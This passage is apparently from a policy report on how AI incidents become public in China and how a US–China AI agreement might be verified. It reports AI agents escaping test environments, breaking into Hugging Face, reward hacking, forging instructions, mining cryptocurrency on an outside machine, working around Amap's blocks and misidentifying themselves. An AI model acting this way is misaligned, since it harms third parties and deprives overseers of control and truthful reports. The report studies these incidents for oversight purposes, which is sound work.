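Other organisations had submitted most of the entries, including 56% from the security company Clouditera and 22% from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. The list therefore recorded the work of a joint programme and was a poor measure of what GLM-5.3 could find alone.

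By October, Z.ai had removed the list and pointed readers to state databases. Colville, an analyst at ASPI, writes that Z.ai had claimed to list only flaws that were already public. That claim is consistent with the earlier count if the list gave details of the 53 and only a number for the rest.

Z.ai's reason for removing the list is unknown. Colville infers that the government may stop Chinese developers from disclosing things they want to disclose. The switch to state databases supports his inference, since a company with purely commercial reasons would have little need to mention those databases. But Z.ai may have been following an existing rule without being ordered to remove the list. It may also have decided that a public count of more than a thousand serious flaws, most still under embargo, would attract attackers.

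The flaws may still become public. Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* found that anyone can quickly register for China's two national vulnerability databases and download collections of entries, though the sites are awkward for people who don't read Chinese. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3's weights, so the companies that needed to make repairs got some warning. But outsiders may not be able to tell that the model found a flaw, and a database entry that doesn't name the finder doesn't help them learn what Chinese AI can do.

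### What companies must report, and to whom

Under China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities, a company that discovers a flaw must report it to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform within two days, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Nobody may publish a flaw before a repair is available unless officials approve. The rules also prohibit sharing information about an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation other than the software's maker.

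In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies use to record what their software does. The engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the US nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers in most countries would have done. In December China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

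The penalty was light, but it gave other Chinese companies a reason to be careful about how they disclose flaws in foreign software. Z.ai's list included flaws in projects from the same foundation.

Separate rules cover incidents such as break-ins and data leaks. The CAC issued them in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) explains that all network operators in China, including foreign ones, must report an incident above a certain size within four hours and submit a full account later. A leak of more than 1 million citizens' personal information, for example, is large enough. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime to address AI* adds that the measures combine duties previously scattered across several laws, and relates them to infrastructure inside China.

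It is uncertain how officials would apply these rules to an AI accident. A threshold based on damage could exclude the events safety researchers could learn the most from. If an agent escaped from a test and reached someone else's server but did no harm there, the incident would be an important warning, but it might be too small to report. A break-in at a foreign company might also fall outside the rules, because the damaged network would not be in China.

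The Chinese government may learn of accidents that meet the threshold more quickly than other governments do. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry over agents that had entered government websites without permission, and acknowledged that the company should have told the Australian government sooner. A company that obeyed a four-hour reporting deadline could not delay telling its own government in this way. The deadline does not require companies to tell foreign governments or the public.

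### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

The best-documented AI accident so far involved a US developer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. If Hugging Face had said nothing, the public would have depended on OpenAI to find the cause and announce it.

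No general US federal law required either company to tell the public. Thorbecke reports in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has written that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet. The United States therefore learned of the accident more through a victim's choice to disclose it than through its laws.

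Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, to analyse the break-in after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests.

A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have more reasons to stay silent. It would have to report a serious break-in to officials, and publishing anything would be risky if they preferred to keep the matter private. Colville concludes that outsiders can rely less on developers and victims in China to disclose accidents. He also points to a well-documented decline under Xi Jinping in public information about all kinds of emergencies.

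### What developers have admitted

Colville searched the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 for signs of accidents. The papers all report reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and scored it by points. The agent went round in circles hitting the same three targets and earned more points than human players without finishing the race. Similarly, an agent given a programming problem may look up the answer online instead of solving it.

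| Developer | What it reported, in Colville's reading |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing |
| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used network access they already had to look for answers outside the test |
| DeepSeek | Agents did the same, got round some limits on access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, with nothing about leaving the test environment |
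| Alibaba | In a comparison of several companies' models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the test environment, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried |

DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). DeepSeek also said it had tightened its access controls in response. A company gains little by inventing such problems, so these admissions are believable. Alibaba's finding about Z.ai is weaker evidence because the two companies compete, although Alibaba also reported attempts by its own model. Alibaba did not measure whether any of these attempts succeeded.

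No developer reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside party. The nearest case involved ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes its developers' report that it had connected to an outside computer without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alarms detected the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the other machine. This report is good evidence that Chinese researchers can publish an embarrassing loss of control, at least when the damage stays inside the company.

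Developers also leave problems out of their own accounts. Moonshot wrote that it had trouble controlling its agent, but did not mention that the agent tended to leave the test environment in search of answers. In August the US start-up Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 in an environment that had been mistakenly set up to allow access to some websites, and the model went straight to one of them. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 also got past the limits of a UK AISI test environment that month, which may be the same episode. According to Ding and Anderson, the model did not try to break into other companies' websites.

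Moonshot may never have seen this behaviour in its own tests, or may have thought it too minor to report. Either way, readers of its paper would not have expected it. Outsiders found it because they could run the model themselves, but they can't repeat an accident that happened during training on a company's private network.

### Tencent's agents and the zoo

In October 2026, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers exposed what appears to be the first incident of this kind that a major Chinese company has acknowledged. From 28 September to 8 October, agents on Tencent's cloud service repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. When Amap blocked them, the agents tried other ways to get it.

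The group noticed the agents because they were using public web services that keep visible records, and then looked for their origin. The agents left their results in online inboxes, and 13 of the 14 readable ones were created from Tencent's servers in Hong Kong, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). The name of a server that relayed their traffic also contained letters that Tencent uses for its Hunyuan models.

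Tencent responded on 16 October, two days after the group's full report. It said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had not intended them to browse in this way. It found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and said it was strengthening its network controls and monitoring. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed or returned nothing useful, and that the group found no evidence of a breach of Amap's main defences.

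Outsiders correctly traced the agents to Tencent but could not establish which model was involved. On the busiest day, 211 of 1,810 records carried the label "claude", and some agents said they were Anthropic's Claude when the researchers contacted them. The researchers doubted this. When they asked Tencent's own Hy3 model what it was, it also claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 attempts. They thought the agents' code looked more like the work of Hunyuan models or Z.ai's GLM. Tencent then said its Hunyuan models were not responsible. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* relays the group's preferred explanation, that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. Outsiders can't read Tencent's logs, which could settle the question.

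Encouragingly, Tencent confirmed the main finding within days, and nothing suggests that officials tried to prevent it. But the company had little to lose by admitting that some agents had been too persistent about a zoo, so its openness is weak evidence of what it would do after a serious accident. Alibaba, the target, declined to comment even after the group had published. Swarmchasers would probably have seen nothing if the agents had used only private services inside mainland China.

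Rowan Howard-Jones, a member of the group, proposes that companies agree on a common set of facts to disclose after every incident. This would help outsiders compare cases, but only once a company had admitted an incident.

### Foreign victims, regulators and employees

A foreign company that suffered a break-in could publish its findings, as Hugging Face did, and the Chinese government could do little to stop it. But the company would struggle to show who was responsible. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so traces of one do not show that its developer was involved. In October CrowdStrike researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A victim who recognised the model would still have to work out whether a person had directed the attack or an agent had escaped from a test, and the answer would probably be in records in China.

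Chinese regulators could also announce an accident, since they should learn of the worst ones within hours. They discuss the danger in public. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director in the CAC, said that incidents in which models had escaped their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether she meant American or Chinese companies. Regulators could also inform other governments without telling the public, for instance through the US–China channel for AI incidents, which was announced in September.

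Some Chinese experts argue for more openness. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, warned that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is a matter of time if problems are covered up. He made the argument in *Study Times*, a newspaper used to train Communist Party officials, so it has at least reached people who might one day decide whether to announce an accident.

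Employees are the least likely source of news about an accident. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, and engineers who spoke to foreigners would also be subject to the secrecy rules and travel controls.

### From "none reported" to "none occurred"

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It found no evidence that a Chinese AI agent had independently escaped to the wider internet, The Straits Times reports. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that incidents might not be publicly reported.

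How much the absence of reports proves depends on how many independent ways an accident has of becoming known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an accident the developer has a 30% chance of disclosing it, the victim 50%, an employee 20% and a foreign observer 20%. If each acts independently, the chance that the accident becomes public is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 78%

If three accidents had happened, the chance that none became public would be only about 1%. Now suppose that in a second country, a single official instruction can silence the developer, the victim and the employee, leaving only the foreign observer. The chance that any one accident becomes public falls to 20%, so three accidents would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). An outsider who had heard of no accidents could nearly rule out three in the first country, but not in the second.

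A more innocent explanation for the lack of reports is that Chinese models may not yet have been capable enough to cause the accidents that US developers have had, as Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested. In July CAC officials told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading US rivals. On that estimate, Chinese models would match the US models of July 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027, or somewhat later if the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model. The lack of reports of a similar Chinese accident before then is roughly what one would expect even if Chinese companies were completely open.

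This explanation will weaken as the models improve. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in The Korea Times, and its companies are investing heavily in agents. With so many developers, some are bound to run careless tests.

The lack of reports is much better evidence about accidents abroad than about accidents inside China. If a Chinese AI agent had seriously damaged a company in Europe or the United States, the victim would probably have noticed and would have had no reason to protect the developer. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that such accidents have been rare, though a victim might have blamed ordinary hackers. If an agent had shut down a hospital's computers in a Chinese city, the developer, the hospital and the regulator could all have kept quiet, and foreigners would not have seen the accident on their own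 networks.

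## Checking a US–China agreement on AI

Outsiders would depend less on Chinese companies to disclose accidents if China had promised to report them to other governments. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has published a way to check what the other tells it.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators worked out the arrangement in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* relays the Chinese commerce ministry's account that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, were to set up the dialogue and had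 already held a first session.

The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments but uses the term AI.

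The published commitments are real but very modest, because a government can exchange views without disclosing any test results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet came out shortly after they wrote this, but a fact sheet is one government's summary of a meeting, not a text signed by both sides.

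Bessent later described a more ambitious agenda. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics. China's public summary listed none of this.

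#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The nearest Chinese wording is in a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That could refer to civilian systems as easily as to weapons.

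Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

#### Thresholds, staffing and verification

When the White House announced the incident channel, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) observed that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to use it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained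 how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. The governments may have settled some of these points in private.

A reporting threshold would make the channel much more useful to outsiders, even without inspections. Suppose the two governments had agreed to report any AI agent that entered another organisation's computers, within a week of learning about it. If foreign researchers later found an unreported case, the United States could show that China had broken a specific promise. Under the present terms, China could reply that the incident was not serious enough to report, so Washington can infer very little from its silence.

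The channel could still help in a crisis. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A quick message might prevent that if the other side believed it. But the channel carries only what a government decides to send, so the other side cannot use it to confirm that a message is true or that no other accident has happened.

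### China's AI safety association as a counterpart

China's closest equivalent to CAISI and UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing bodies that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 to represent the country in international discussions of AI safety.

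CnAISDA is well placed for the technical exchanges that Bessent described, because its members build AI tests and know Chinese developers. They could compare methods with CAISI, or both groups could run the same test on the same open-weight model. If their results differed, they could look for the cause together without either having to reveal a secret.

A network of research institutions is a much weaker counterpart for checking an agreement, because it cannot order DeepSeek to hand over its training logs, admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, or protect an engineer who reports a violation. CAISI has limited power over US developers too, but it belongs to a government department. For binding commitments, the United States would need to deal with the Chinese ministries that control data centres, exports and state secrets.

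The official dialogue has a different weakness because He and Bessent are trade negotiators. Unlike CnAISDA, they have the authority to make commitments, but they would need technical staff to tell them whether anyone could check those commitments. CnAISDA could supply some of that expertise on the Chinese side if Beijing gave it a role.

### What a limit on training would require

Suppose the two countries agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP unless the model passed certain tests. A government would have to show that its declared runs followed the rule and that it had no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the US research organisation RAND, divide this problem into four questions:

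- Did the developer carry out the declared training as it claims?
- Do the declared model, data and code comply with the rule?
- Did the declared data centres do any large undeclared work?
- Are there any large undeclared data centres?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the state will build the data centre, and the whole system will be only about 30% effective against it. A second, independent method with a 40% chance of finding the site would raise the chance of detection to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%. Inspectors therefore gain most by adding methods where the existing ones are weakest.

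Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This limit makes checking manageable, because such projects need a lot of equipment, power and staff, but it also means that most of these methods would be little help in checking the military understanding reached in Shenzhen. A small model may be enough to control a weapon, and a soldier could remove the requirement for human approval by changing a setting. Neither would involve a large computation that inspectors could detect.

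The main methods differ in what they can find and in how much cooperation they need. The assessments below largely follow Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Needs the state's consent? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips missing from declared sites | Secret production or smuggling | Yes, for access to factories and records | Possible with existing methods, but nobody has set up such a system |
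| Satellite images and estimates of power use | Large data centres | Underground or scattered sites, or ordinary industrial buildings | No, for satellites | In use, but the evidence is indirect |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips or altered equipment | Delay, or moving equipment before a visit | Yes | Well established in arms control |
| Records made by the chips | Undeclared or misdescribed computation | Hacking the security features or using older chips | Yes | Current security is probably too weak |
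| Sensors and network monitors beside the chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Tampering, or disguising one job as another | Yes | Needs research and trials |
| Partial re-running | False training logs | Logs and data designed to pass the test | Yes | Tested in research, vulnerable to forgery |
| Protected whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams and threats | Yes, for an official programme | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

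### Counting chips: Huawei's Ascend

A government that knew how many advanced chips another country had could estimate the maximum size of that country's training runs. China has legally imported Nvidia chips, an uncertain number of smuggled ones, and domestic chips, most importantly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei does not publish production records that outsiders can check.

US leaders have given different impressions of Chinese chipmaking. On 20 November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind". The same day, according to KJZZ, Trump said that if the United States would not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Both statements could be true, since a country can make many chips that are years behind the best ones, but neither gives the figures needed to verify an agreement.

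Outsiders have to build that number from several uncertain parts. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of fast memory. An estimate therefore depends on three things:

- **Yield,** the share of dies that work.
- **Stockpiled dies** from earlier years, which a company can use in addition to new ones.
- **Memory,** because two good dies without it do not make a usable chip.

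Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories produce 1.2 million Ascend dies in a year, that each finished chip can perform 800 trillion operations a second, and that training uses 35% of this speed. The last column shows how much computing all the chips together could do in 90 days.

| Assumptions | Working dies | Finished chips | Computing in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% yield, no stockpile | 240,000 | 120,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
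| 50% yield, no stockpile | 600,000 | 300,000 | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% yield and 1 million stockpiled dies | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The same dies, but memory for only 400,000 chips | 1.6 million | 400,000 | 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Two analysts could agree on the number of new dies and still differ almost sevenfold on the number of chips if one assumed a poor yield and no stockpile, while the other assumed a good yield, a large stockpile and plenty of memory. Losses when dies and memory are assembled into finished chips would lower the figure in every row.

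On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 46,000 chips for 90 days. China would have enough chips for two such runs at once on the lowest estimate, and for 17 on the highest. The uncertainty would therefore matter little to a verifier who only wanted to know whether China could make one such run with its own chips, but it would matter a great deal if the verifier had to make sure that no group of 46,000 chips was missing.

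The table also overstates what any one developer could do. The chips are divided among different companies, which use many of them to serve customers. It is also difficult to connect tens of thousands of chips so that they work well together, and a cluster that ran at 20% of its maximum speed instead of 35% would need 80,000 chips for the same run.

#### What an agreement would add

An agreement could replace most of these assumptions with records. Inspectors could count the dies leaving a factory, the memory entering an assembly plant and the finished chips coming out. If a plant received memory for 400,000 chips and declared only 250,000 finished chips, it would have to account for the rest. A false figure at one factory would conflict with the figures at another, so a state hiding chips would have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

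Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Random checks work well when many chips are missing. If 5% of the chips on a register of 100,000 have gone to a secret site, inspectors who ask to see 100 chips at random have a more than 99% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%).

A random check of a register cannot find unregistered chips. Inspectors would have particular trouble with chips that China made or imported before the agreement, because no outsider saw them arrive. China could declare its existing stock, but others would have to judge whether the declaration was complete, and the table shows how wide the range of plausible totals could be. This gap would shrink as the old chips wore out or became obsolete.

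### Finding undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide completely. If each Ascend chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 46,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts. A site of that size has large power connections and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without the owner's permission.

Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but not which chips are inside or what they are doing. Many factories also use 70 megawatts, so power use is more useful as a reason to investigate a site than as proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other public information as supplements to stronger methods.

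A state could make its site less conspicuous by taking a year over the same training run, which would require about 11,000 chips and 17 megawatts, or by dividing the chips among several buildings. Both methods have drawbacks, because AI advances a lot in a year and distant buildings exchange data slowly, but a state that cared more about secrecy than speed might accept them.

Intelligence agencies could also look for hidden sites by intercepting communications, hacking and using human sources. They do not need consent, and they already have experience with other weapons programmes. But a government often cannot reveal how it obtained such evidence, so other countries would have to take its word. The same problem arose when the unnamed US official accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips.

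### Checking what declared chips did

Even after inspectors locate the chips, they need to find out what the chips have been used for. Alibaba, for example, could declare that a data centre runs customer service software and also use it to train a model at night.

#### Records made by the chips

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that chips should occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and that developers should keep records of each large training run. An inspector could then read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each one matched a declared run.

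Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless it has approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, confirming which code and data produced a model. Another feature, confidential computing, could let a foreign government run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights.

On-chip records would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's activity, but chip security is not yet good enough to rely on them. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features made by leading companies. A hardware flaw is usually permanent, so correcting it could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

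A US–China agreement would make the problem worse, because each side would have to trust the other's chips. The United States would rely on Huawei to build honest record-keeping into its Ascend chips, although Huawei would be one of the companies being inspected. China would have similar doubts about Nvidia chips. In principle, both sides could examine the designs and take apart a random sample of chips, but companies treat those designs as trade secrets.

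#### Separate monitors

Inspectors could attach their own devices to existing equipment. A network monitor would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a power sensor would indicate how heavily the chips were being used. Engineers from both countries could design the devices together, keep them simple and inspect them for hidden functions.

Power readings would help inspectors account for all the computing a data centre did. If the declared job should have kept the chips busy for 30 days but they ran at full power for 60, the developer would have to explain the difference.

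A more careful cheat would claim that its training was less efficient than it was. Suppose a developer says that its chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed during training when they actually reached 40%. If inspectors cannot tell the difference, the developer can hide a second run a third as large as the declared one. The estimates for DeepSeek's V3, 17% and 33%, were even further apart. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of normal utilisation among the open research problems.

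#### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test a training log without repeating the whole run. They can use any two neighbouring copies of the weights that the developer saved along the way:

1. The developer declares its code, its data and all the saved copies.
2. The inspectors choose a segment at random, after the developer has committed to the declaration.
3. They load the copy from the start of the segment and train it on the declared data.
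4. They compare the result with the developer's copy from the end of the segment.

If the log is accurate, the two results should be nearly the same, but they may not be identical because chips round numbers and combine them in slightly different orders. The inspectors therefore have to allow a small difference, and a dishonest developer can try to hide a false step within it.

The number of segments to check depends on how much of the log might be false. Suppose a log has 1,000 segments and the inspectors re-run 50 of them, using about 5% of the original computation. If 50 segments are false, the inspectors have about a 93% chance of choosing at least one. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to about 40%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a brief period of forbidden training, although it is good at catching a largely invented log.

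A developer might also forge copies that pass the comparison without having done the training. Baker and colleagues propose additional tests for such forgeries and for data designed to deceive the inspectors, but they describe the problem as unsolved.

If DeepSeek gave inspectors V3's training data and saved weights, they could confirm the number of tokens it declared. To find unlisted failed runs, they would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

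### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees could reveal any kind of violation, including one that chip records and sensors missed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%. If the state limits the project to 30 people, that chance falls to 26%. If it keeps all 200 but frightens them enough to cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

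China's controls on travel by AI staff and their families suggest that the lowest estimate may be the most realistic there. To make reporting safer, the agreement could guarantee that selected employees may travel abroad with their families for private interviews, and that reporting a treaty violation does not count as leaking state secrets. If China then refused to let a particular engineer travel, inspectors would have grounds for a formal complaint, though they would not know what the engineer would have said.

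Inspectors could also interview staff routinely, so that nobody attracts suspicion by talking to an inspector. They could ask several engineers separately about the same training run and look for contradictions. This works better for technical details than for general promises, because ten people would struggle to invent the same history of crashes, restarts and changes to the data.

### Secrets and mutual distrust

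Any developer would worry that inspectors might steal its weights or training methods. A model is easier to steal than a missile because a person can carry a copy out of the building on a small storage device. Governments would have another reason to refuse inspections if the data centre also served the armed forces.

Baker and colleagues propose a shared testing centre to reduce this risk. The inspecting government would supply and operate the computers so it could trust the results. The inspected government would control the building, its outside connections and everything people carried out, so it could protect the model. The computers would receive large amounts of confidential information but release very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

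UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already piloted confidential computing for AI safety tests. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the system would withstand an attack by a major intelligence service.

States that kept many secrets from each other have accepted intrusive inspections. From 1988, American inspectors were permanently stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Baker and colleagues note that the two countries also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that host-country representatives accompanied visiting inspectors at all times. China accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

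These cases show that inspection is possible even in secretive, authoritarian states. They are a weaker guide to how much AI inspections would reveal. Inspectors at a missile factory could count large objects as they left the gate, but AI inspectors would have to establish what calculations had been run, which they could not see. Chemical inspections are more comparable in one respect, because they also take place at commercial plants with trade secrets.

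Inspectors would sometimes find ambiguous evidence, such as a power reading that does not match a declared job, which could come from a faulty sensor or a secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the data centre. The governments would need to agree on these steps beforehand, or each disputed reading could become a diplomatic crisis.

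### Falling compute needs

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Developers can also save compute by distilling an existing model, and people can adapt published weights on a few chips.

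The governments could lower the limit over time, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller data centres, eventually including those of universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can indefinitely prevent a particular AI ability from spreading. They propose monitoring only the largest projects, so that governments can learn about new dangers and prepare defences before cheaper models have the same abilities. Governments that needed more time could slow the growth in computing by restricting chip production, at considerable economic cost.

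A limit on training would do little against a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so the agreement would also have to cover the release of weights.

### Whether the United States would accept inspections

The United States would also have to open its data centres to inspection, although debate about verification often focuses on Chinese secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic would have at least as much to lose from a leak as DeepSeek or Moonshot. American officials might also refuse to let Chinese inspectors near computers that US intelligence agencies use.

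The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the same week he announced joint guardrails with Xi. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing gives up little by taking that position while nobody is proposing to inspect Chinese data centres.

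US officials might find verification more attractive if it replaced some of their chip controls, which cover civilian uses as well as the military uses that worry them. Baker and colleagues argue that US companies might be able to sell more chips to Chinese customers without added risk if the United States could verify how those customers used them. US policy is currently moving towards tighter controls, as the November restrictions on chips in overseas data centres show.

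The two governments could make some progress without much trust. They could define a reportable incident and name the officials who answer the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Engineers could also build monitoring devices and invite experts from both countries to try to break them before anyone installs one in a working data centre. These trials would not require either country to limit its AI. Baker and colleagues argue that the technical methods will probably remain easy to evade until someone runs such trials.
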